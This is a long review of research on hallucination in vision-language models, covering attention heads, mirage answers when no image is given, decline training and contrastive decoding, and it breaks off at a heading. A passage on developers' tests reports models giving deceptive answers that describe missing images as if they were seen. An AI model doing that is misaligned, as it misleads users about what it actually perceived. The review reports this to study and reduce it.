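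Several studies from 2025 describe what encoders get wrong. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP matches images with text well but captures fine detail less well than DINOv2, an encoder trained with a focus on vision. On its benchmark of ten kinds of hallucination, the choice of encoder changed which errors a model made. *SHIELD* (2025) describes encoders that overemphasise frequent visual patterns and represent objects common in their training data even when the input is meaningless. Such an encoder could lead a model to report a fork that isn't there without any influence from the text, as could the statistical bias that Leng and colleagues distinguish from the language prior. If outputs with and without the image were then compared, the fork would count as evidence that the model used the image.

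*Watch Closely* (2025) focuses on small objects. As a demonstration, it shrinks a car in a picture while keeping a person the same size, and tracks how the model's logits change. Small objects may give the encoder too little detail, and an early visual error can then make further false words more likely, which makes the two causes hard to separate. In the dining table example, a small, half-hidden cup could weaken the influence of the image tokens enough for the model to output "fork", even with the same language prior as before.

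## Which parts of the network choose between image and prior knowledge?

Information about a banana's colour enters the model through image tokens, which may be hundreds of positions before the last one, where the answer is generated. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own attention weights and carry information between positions. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Several recent studies have looked for the heads that determine whether an answer follows the image or the model's stored knowledge.

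### What an attention head carries

A head working at the last position, $i$, computes a query vector there and compares it with a key vector from each position $j$ in the input. The better the match, the larger the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each position also supplies a value vector $v_j$, the content that the head can copy, and the head's output is the weighted sum

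$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds this output to the activations at the last position, where later layers can use it. If a head attends to the patches that show the cup, and their values contain features of a cup, the logit of "cup" rises.

An attention head's output is a sum of the tokens' value vectors weighted by attention, so the image's influence depends on both the vectors and the weights. Many studies measure that influence by the share of attention that falls on image tokens, and some methods try to reduce hallucination by amplifying that share. Suppose the cup's patches would add 10 to the logit of "cup" if a head gave them all its attention, and a blank patch of tablecloth would add nothing. A head with 55% of its attention on the tablecloth and 5% on the cup adds 0.5. A head with only 20% of its attention on the image, all of it on the cup, adds 2, which is four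 times the effect with a third of the image attention.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) splits a token's contribution to a head's output into three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The contributions of all positions add up to 1. A token with a large weight still contributes little if its value vector is short or at right angles to the output.

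Images commonly contain visual attention sinks, which *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes as tokens with little meaning that nevertheless attract a lot of attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. Gemma 4 is an exception because its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, so the error in using attention share to measure a token's contribution depends on the model.

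Comparisons between real and hallucinated objects can also mislead because the two tend to appear at different positions in a caption. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured the image attention of object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 photographs. Real objects received more image attention on average than hallucinated ones. But image attention falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. At most positions, they received as much attention as real objects or more, so the higher average for real objects does not show that the model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image.

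An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose real objects receive a weight of 0.30 early and 0.10 late, while hallucinated objects receive 0.32 early and 0.12 late. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the hallucinated ones come late, real objects average 0.26 and hallucinated ones 0.16, even though hallucinated objects receive more in both halves. Repetition adds to the effect, since first mentions attract more image attention than later ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects nearly vanished.

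### Blue strawberries and two questions

Researchers have to intervene on heads to find the ones that matter. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each, one about the visible colour ("What color is this strawberry here?") and one about stored knowledge ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). They tested Qwen2.5-VL at 3B and 7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and PaliGemma at 3B and 10B.

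The models answered 86 to 96% of the questions correctly when picture and question did not conflict. When the researchers showed pictures like the blue strawberry and asked for the usual colour, accuracy fell to between 17.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and 55.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), because the models tended to report the colour in the picture. The rest of the study uses only pictures for which a model correctly gave both the pictured and the usual colour when asked, from 73 of 467 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 212 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results therefore describe only a minority of the pictures for every model.

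For each of these pictures, Lietzow and colleagues ran the model with both questions and copied activations at the last position from one run into the other. They did this in both directions and scored each component by

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the source run supplies the activation and the target run receives it. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 that it fully reproduced the source run's preference.

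Patching whole layers showed that the choice forms over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Patching in activations from the visible-colour run flipped half of the usual-colour answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse patch flipped half of the visible-colour answers. The paper interprets this lag as a sign that the model retrieves the visible colour by default and needs extra computation to replace it with the stored usual colour.

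Patching single heads then identified "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the source run in both directions, and "suppressing" heads, which opposed that shift. Together they make up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads, but the researchers selected heads more than two standard deviations from the average on the main axis of variation, and about 4.6% of a normal distribution lies that far out regardless of what the heads do. Removing the heads provides better evidence that few of them matter.

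Lietzow and colleagues set the output of all the promoting heads to zero at the last position. The table shows the share of answers that flipped to the competing colour. It also shows results for a different set of heads, which the researchers found by keeping the question fixed and swapping the picture.

| Model | Promoting heads removed | Usual colour requested, % flipped | Visible colour requested, % flipped | Heads found by swapping pictures: usual / visible, % flipped |
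|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

Without the promoting heads, the models answered "blue" to both questions. As a rough control, removing the suppressing heads instead flipped at most 19.2% of the usual-colour answers. The models therefore need the promoting heads to answer from stored knowledge when the picture conflicts with it.

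It is less certain that these heads weigh the picture against memory. They may instead detect the word "usually" and signal that the question is about strawberries in general. Removing them would then make the model treat both questions as being about the picture, which would produce the same results. The paper acknowledges that its contrast between prompts may partly measure this, and offers the last column as a check. At most 40.6% of visible-colour answers flipped there, well below 68 to 96%. But the asymmetry reversed in the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, where removing these heads damaged visible-colour answers far more than usual-colour ones. Visible-colour answers therefore also depend on particular heads, and the claim that vision is the default depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads.

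The heads are not specific to colour. When applied to 42 unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same procedure found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Removing the promoting heads found on these scenes flipped 38 to 59% of the answers that were based on stored knowledge, compared with 4 to 14% of those based on the picture. Only 17 to 33 scenes per model produced a conflict, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

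### Routing heads and writing heads

The selected heads do two jobs. To separate them, Lietzow and colleagues subtracted each head's output under one question from its output under the other and converted the difference into word scores with the logit lens. In every model, a few late heads placed the visible colour among the top 20 words in more than 80% of cases. These writing heads add the answer itself to the activations at the last position. Most of the other selected heads almost never produced the colour word, despite their strong effect on the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call these routing heads because they influence which information reaches the later layers.

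In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, routing is visible in the attention weights. On average, the selected heads gave 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the question was about the visible colour than when it was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the selected heads gave the image 50 to 90% of their attention, with almost no difference between the two questions. Yet removing PaliGemma's promoting heads still flipped 89 to 96% of the usual-colour answers. The content these heads copy must therefore change while their attention stays in place. Measuring only attention share would miss this change.

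The number of heads involved also varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head flipped 58.7% of the usual-colour answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head flipped no more than 9.4%, although removing the whole group flipped 68.4%. Testing heads one at a time could therefore miss a mechanism spread across many of them.

### A wolf howling at the sun

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), Ortu, Jin and colleagues paired odd pictures with unfinished sentences that did not ask for either the usual or the visible answer. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence was "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

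The main measure, factual accuracy, is the share of sentences for which the word from stored knowledge has a higher logit than the word from the picture. With the pictures present, it was 27% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 24% in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last position and counted how often it favoured each word. They then selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured stored knowledge and the 20 that most consistently favoured the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads gave about 61% of their attention to image tokens and the knowledge-favouring heads about 29%, compared with an average of 22% for all heads.

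The intervention changes these weights at the last position by a factor that depends on a strength $\lambda$:

$$\alpha_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{image}} \qquad \alpha_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{text}}$$

The first change applies to the image-favouring heads and the second to the knowledge-favouring ones. In LLaVA-NeXT, positive values of $\lambda$ raised factual accuracy from 27% to as much as 74%, and negative values lowered it to 16%. In Gemma 3, factual accuracy rose to 83%. Rescaling 100 randomly chosen heads in the same way caused no substantial change, so the effect does not come from disturbing attention in general. But the control is not fully matched, because an average head has much less image attention to rescale.

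The 74% counts cases where the model ranks "moon" above "sun", even when other words rank above both. At $\lambda = 3$, the strongest setting the researchers considered plausible, the average rank of the knowledge-based word in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st. That setting also multiplies image attention by −2, so the heads subtract what they would normally copy from the picture. Ordinary attention weights are never negative. The experiment therefore shows that these heads can influence the choice, but gives less evidence of how strongly they do so in normal use.

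### Why the results seem to conflict

These two studies emphasise how often the picture overrides stored knowledge, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, in their study of ten models, examined cases in which stored knowledge overrides the picture. The rates are less contradictory than the descriptions:

| Study | What the text calls for | Answers that follow stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Visible colour | 4–42% |
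| Ortu and colleagues | Either word | 24–27% |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Usual colour | 18–56% |

In nearly every model, answers follow the image more often than stored knowledge, even when the question asks for stored knowledge. When a question asks for the visible colour, the errors are answers that follow the prior, whereas for a question about the usual colour they are answers that follow the image. The recoloured object is also prominent in these pictures, which may favour the image more than a small cup at the edge of a table would.

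The patching results also differ, because the two studies compared different kinds of runs. Lietzow and colleagues changed answers by patching the last position, while in the ten-model study the same method switched only 0 to 1% of outputs from the visible colour to the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues used the same blue strawberry in both runs and changed only the question. The image tokens therefore carry the same colour in both runs, which differ in whether the last position uses it, so a patch there can transfer the choice. In the ten-model study, the runs contain different pictures. A patch at the last position brings in some information about a yellow banana, but the image tokens still encode a blue one, and heads in later layers read the blue from them again unless the image tokens are replaced.

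The effect of patching also depends on the layer. After the last layer, the activations at the last position fully determine the next word, so patching them must change the output, whichever input differs. Lietzow and colleagues swapped pictures and found effects at the last position in the second half of the network. The failure in the ten-model study therefore applies only to the layers it patched, which are near the point where the visible colour overtakes the stored one. After those layers, attention heads can still draw information from the image.

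### From colours to absent objects

The heads that pass on the visible colour of a blue strawberry may not decide whether a model reports a fork on an empty table, where there is no comparable visual feature to pass on. An experiment by Ortu and colleagues gives direct reason to doubt that the same heads decide both. They removed all image attention from their 20 image-favouring heads and asked the models 1,000 POPE questions. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 84% in Gemma 3 12B, but fell to 50% when the image itself was removed. Other heads may have compensated, and removing attention ($\lambda = 1$) is milder than reversing it, but the models evidently don't need these heads to recognise objects.

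In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used POPE's adversarial questions to look for the components that choose between image and prior knowledge. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and InternVL3 at 8B and 14B. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the original activations one block at a time, where a block is either all of a layer's attention heads or its MLP, which processes each position separately. Blocks that favoured the right answer more in correct cases than in incorrect ones form a "grounding pathway", mostly in the middle and late layers. Blocks with the opposite pattern form a "hallucination pathway", mostly in early layers and near the ends of the network.

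Scaling down the hallucination pathway reduced false "yes" answers by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by 76% in Llama-3.2-Vision, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Scaling the same number of random blocks slightly increased false "yes" answers in the three models tested. This is good causal evidence that particular blocks matter for judging whether an object is present, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. LLaVA-1.6's rate fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of about four answers if half of the 400 test questions were about absent objects. Llama-3.2-Vision's rate fell by 14 points, which should raise accuracy on a balanced test by 7 points if the model still recognises the objects that are present. If accuracy stayed level instead, the model would be missing more of those objects, which is the response bias that POPE scores can hide.

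When the models hallucinated, restoring the grounding pathway pushed all five towards the false "yes". Liu and colleagues conclude that the language prior now controls these blocks. However, the restored activations come from a run that ended in "yes", so any block that contributes to the answer should push the model towards "yes". Noise in the image tokens would also not remove a prior that came only from the text. The effect of restoration therefore suggests that something in the picture, perhaps the laid table, helped to produce the false answer about the fork.

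When the researchers applied the same scaling to AMBER, a benchmark with several kinds of hallucination, errors about relations fell by 36 to 47% in three of the models. Errors about attributes, which include colour, fell meaningfully only in Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B. This is the clearest sign that findings about colour apply only partly to absent objects.

The result differs when the false object comes from the user. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that presuppose an absent object, then replaced each attention head's activation with its activation from a neutral question about the same image. Heads that promoted the false premise were widely spread, while the opposing effect was concentrated in fewer heads. Removing the promoting heads lowered the hallucination rate from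 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B, while removing random heads had little effect. The same heads mattered for false premises about attributes and relations in all five models tested. These heads seem to make the model agree with the user's wording, which need not involve prior knowledge of which objects usually appear in a scene.

Captioning is closer to the original problem because the prompt doesn't name the object. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose removal most affected the probability of hallucinated words. On 200 test images, fine-tuning only these heads reduced the share of captions with a false object from 40% to 10%, while fine-tuning random heads in the same layers left it at 40%. Some of the improvement came from shorter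 captions, which averaged 28 words instead of 61 after fine-tuning in a larger test of 400 images.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, intervened on the image instead, masking the patches that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to most when it named a false object and then generating the caption again. The false object disappeared about twice as often as it persisted. When it persisted, attention moved to other patches, which may mean that the word didn't depend on any particular part of the image. Masking can also change the rest of the caption, so a disappearance doesn't prove that those patches caused the error. Still, the 2:1 ratio is hard to reconcile with the view that false objects come only from the language prior, and it suggests that ambiguous shapes in the image often contribute.

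## What do models report when no image is given?

When a vision-language model receives no image, anything it describes must come from the words of the request and from what it learned in training. An ambiguous shape in the picture cannot explain a false object in this case. A missing image is the limiting case of object hallucination because visual grounding is impossible.

### Two hundred questions about nothing

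In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without giving them an image. They call a response a mirage if it describes visual input that does not exist, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption. They distinguish this from hallucination, which adds false details to a real input. A mirage can contain the right answer if the model can infer it from the question.

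Phantom-0 is a test of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, floor plans and paintings. The researchers sent each question as text alone and used GPT-5 to check whether the response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. This rate, averaged over the categories, was above 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

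The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue a histology slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it referred to "my" scan and asked for a final diagnosis.

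The prompt's wording had a large effect on the rates. A common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100%. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised them. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but the attachment statement removed most of that difference. Because the statement is a false claim by the user, part of the increase may be the deference to users that DO-Bench measures.

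The rates also depend on the judge, which sees only the response. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the same judging prompt with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels. Agreement was high for blank images, with a kappa of at least 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much lower for wrong images, because the judge often counted a correct objection as a mirage. Phantom-0 is closer to the blank-image case, so its judge is probably adequate.

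### What benchmark scores without images mean

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks with and without their images or videos, and defined

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when no image was given. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

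The formula does not correct for guessing. If a model scores 50% on yes/no questions without images by guessing at random, and 80% with images, its mirage score is 62.5%. The published counts allow a comparison with chance for three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy without images, then with images.

| Benchmark | Random choice, % | GPT-5.1, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % | Gemini 3 Pro, % |
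|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

All nine results without images are well above chance, so the questions contain a good deal of information about their answers. But Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55% of its accuracy without images, and on the first two benchmarks that remaining accuracy was smaller than the gain from adding images. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain for every model and benchmark. The counts come from the paper's later filtering of the benchmarks, and the discrepancy might be due to a separate run.

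Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 training questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and wrong options, which the radiologists had no comparable opportunity to do. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of vision, but it doesn't show whether a model that receives an X-ray uses it.

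The same distinction applies to the 70 to 80%. A model that can answer a question from the text may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to label the with-image answers that did not depend on it. It then tests whether a probe can recover those labels from the model's activations.

Images also matter much more for some tasks than for others. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten kinds of question to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On average, images raised accuracy from 12 to 89% for scanned documents and from 9 to 84% for text in photographs, but only from 41 to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM. The models are plainly using the image when they read documents. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so these averages mostly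 describe the other four models. Without images, the models also declined to answer far more often on documents than on medical multiple-choice questions, where the listed options encourage them to pick one.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 23 to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks in the table. Much of this removal is due to lucky guesses. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the questions. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models, it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing. It flagged only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

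On the filtered MicroVQA, accuracy with images fell to 15–23%, about chance. The filter keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly from the text alone, so a model that gives the same answers with images scores zero. The low scores could therefore mean that the images had little influence, or that the remaining questions are hard.

### Guessing and describing

Researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with their own method, which doesn't tell the model that the image is missing. They added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it fell in 23, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

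They infer from this that the model has two modes of answering. When told to guess, it would rely cautiously on what the question plainly implies. Otherwise, it would behave as if the image existed and construct it from hidden patterns that it does not use for guessing.

It is hard to see how the imagined image itself could help. Ahmed and colleagues suggest, as an assumption, that a model without an image averages over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

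$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ the question, $v$ a possible image and $\varnothing$ the missing image. An image drawn from $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ adds no evidence, because that distribution depends only on the question and on stored knowledge. If accuracy is higher when the prompt does not ask the model to guess, that prompt must bring out more of what the model already knows.

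This could have a simpler explanation than a second mode. The added sentence may make the model cautious, so that it declines or hedges more often, and refusals don't count as correct when accuracy is compared. Instructions can strongly affect caution. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if the image did not support the question, the rate at which it answered questions about blank or wrong images fell from about 45% to 7%, but it also refused 38% of questions about the correct image. Telling it to answer directly doubled the rate of unsupported answers to 90%.

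Another possible explanation is that the model remembers the benchmark. Naming the benchmark in the prompt increased Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that familiar wording helps a model retrieve patterns, or even leaked answers, from its training data. A sentence about a removed image makes the prompt less familiar, which may make this retrieval harder. Asking for a reason may also change how the model chooses an answer.

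The experiment shows that asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image, which matters for benchmark design. The evidence for two modes is weak because it comes from one model and one added sentence that changed several things at once. A better test would separately vary whether the model is told the image is missing and whether it is asked to guess. It would also count refusals and include other models.

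### Missing images in developers' own tests

OpenAI measures a similar behaviour by asking models questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave a deceptive response in 87% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content, such as the image, removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The rates on Phantom-0 are far higher than 9%, but its questions cover many more kinds of image, and some of the GPT-5 variants tested on it do not reason before answering.

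The improvement did not last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate was 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, whether or not the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as answering only with an integer. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it was 88.8% with strict rules and 54% with lenient ones. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model following the strict rules instead of abstaining. That explains the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not why GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead measure deception in conversations typical of ordinary use, so they do not show whether this problem has improved.

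A later Anthropic model did better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The missing content was not always an image, so these figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

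### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer to a question about an image. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The difference in their average loss is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$, given the question $Q$ alone or together with the image $V$. If a yes/no question has equally likely answers and the image settles it, ignoring the image costs 0.69. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it costs only 0.33. Predictable questions thus give a model less reason to look.

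That alone does not explain mirages, since a model that reads documents well has learned to use images and may still describe one that is missing. The paper's second point is more relevant. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing in training determines how the model responds to such questions.

Their method, support completion, adds such cases. Each of 3,000 training questions appears with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an image from a different field. The model is trained to answer when the image is correct and to refuse in the other three cases. Before this stage, they train the projector to match each question with its correct image. They applied the full procedure to ten open models, with repeated runs for three of them, and tested it on 1,000 new questions. GPT-5.5 judged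 the responses using captions of the images shown.

The share of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images fell in all 15 runs, from between 45 and 88% to between 3 and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were:

| Image shown | Response counted | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answer | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| From a different field | Unsupported answer | 23.7 | 3.5 |
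| Wrong image of the same kind | Unsupported answer | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | Refusal | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Most of what remained occurred with plausible wrong images, the case closest to a laid table without a fork. Some responses to these images are hard even for people to classify. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. The judge's count of mirages was also higher than the count from the adjudicated human labels.

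False refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25% over the four runs and were most common in the runs with the fewest mirages. In one run of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44% of questions about correct images and its accuracy dropped from 53 to 36%. Much of the difference between runs comes from a response bias like the one in POPE. When the researchers adjusted the logit of the first word of a refusal so that two Qwen runs refused equally often, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points.

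In further training runs, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on correct images alone increased unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data stopped the model from answering questions about blank images, but it still answered 92% of questions about wrong images. Recognizing a black image requires no comparison with the question, let alone reality monitoring. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images also helped little, leaving the rate of unsupported answers at 77%. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully selected ones, so the model apparently needed examples in which the image didn't support the question, but they didn't have to be especially difficult.

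The benefit carried over to MMStar, a benchmark not used for training, where unsupported answers fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy. However, learning to refuse unsuitable images did not measurably improve how the model described suitable ones. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about images that are present, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference within sampling error.

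## How does visual contrastive decoding work?

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a model's output for its language prior, which shows in what the model writes without an image. For every word, VCD runs the model twice, once on the photograph and once on a noisy copy. It then lowers the scores of words that remain likely when noise hides the picture. The method needs no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

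### From two runs to one word

Leng and colleagues make the copy by adding random noise to the photograph in many small steps. Each step multiplies the pixel values by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma$, so after $T$ steps the original picture has a weight of $(1-\gamma)^{T/2}$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and use 500 steps for open-ended descriptions and 999 for POPE. The noise was probably weaker than the formula implies, and the copy probably kept some trace of the picture. By the formula, 500 steps would leave the picture a weight of $0.9^{250}$, less than a hundred-billionth, and the copy would be pure noise, yet LLaVA-1.5's scores still differed between 200 and 999 steps.

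The method assumes that a model given a noisy image relies mainly on its language prior, as in the example of the black banana. Leng and colleagues also found that models named more absent objects when the image was noisy, especially common objects and those that often appear with a dining table. The scores from the noisy image therefore also reflect statistical bias from the training images, and subtracting these scores should reduce both kinds of error.

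Both runs receive the same request $x$ and the same words written so far, $y_{<t}$. If $v$ is the photograph and $v'$ the noisy copy, the new score of a candidate word $y$ is

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\operatorname{logit}(y \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha \operatorname{logit}(y \mid v', x, y_{<t})$$

Each candidate word's new score equals its logit with the original image plus $\alpha$ times the difference between that logit and its logit with the distorted image. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and the default is 1. The model picks the next word from the new scores and adds it to the input of both runs.

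Used alone, the subtraction can promote nonsense. A word with a logit of −3 for the photograph and −9 for the noisy copy is very unlikely in both runs, yet its new score is $2(-3) + 9 = 3$. Leng and colleagues therefore add a plausibility constraint, which keeps a word only if

$$p(y \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \ge \beta \max_w p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, a word stays a candidate only if its original probability is at least a tenth of the top word's, which means its logit is at most 2.3 below the top word's. If the top word has a probability above $1/(1+\beta)$, or about 91%, no other word can qualify, so the subtraction can't change the choice.

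Part of the method's benefit may come from the constraint. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased LLaVA-1.5's score on the hallucination questions of MME, a yes/no benchmark, from 592 to 635, even though a stricter cut-off leaves fewer words for the subtraction to re-rank.

### A dog and a frisbee

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the caption so far reads "On the grass is a". These words make "frisbee" likely enough that the model ranks it slightly above "dog". This invented example considers only those two words.

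| Word | Logit with photograph | Logit with noise | New score ($\alpha=1$) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 45% | 75% |
| frisbee | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 55% | 25% |

The noise lowers the logit of "dog" by 1.5, because the word depended on the picture, but lowers the logit of "frisbee" by only 0.2. The new scores are $2 \times 2.0 - 0.5 = 3.5$ for "dog" and $2 \times 2.2 - 2.0 = 2.4$ for "frisbee". Both words pass the constraint, so "dog", the true word, now has the higher score.

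The formula can also change probabilities when the noisy run contains no useful information. If that run gave both words the same logit, the subtraction would double the original difference between them. The model would become more confident in the word it already ranked higher, raising a probability of 60% to 69%. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that VCD reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of LLaVA-1.5's output on POPE from 0.65 to 0.46. They interpret lower entropy as a sign of better calibration, but a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

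### When the true word loses

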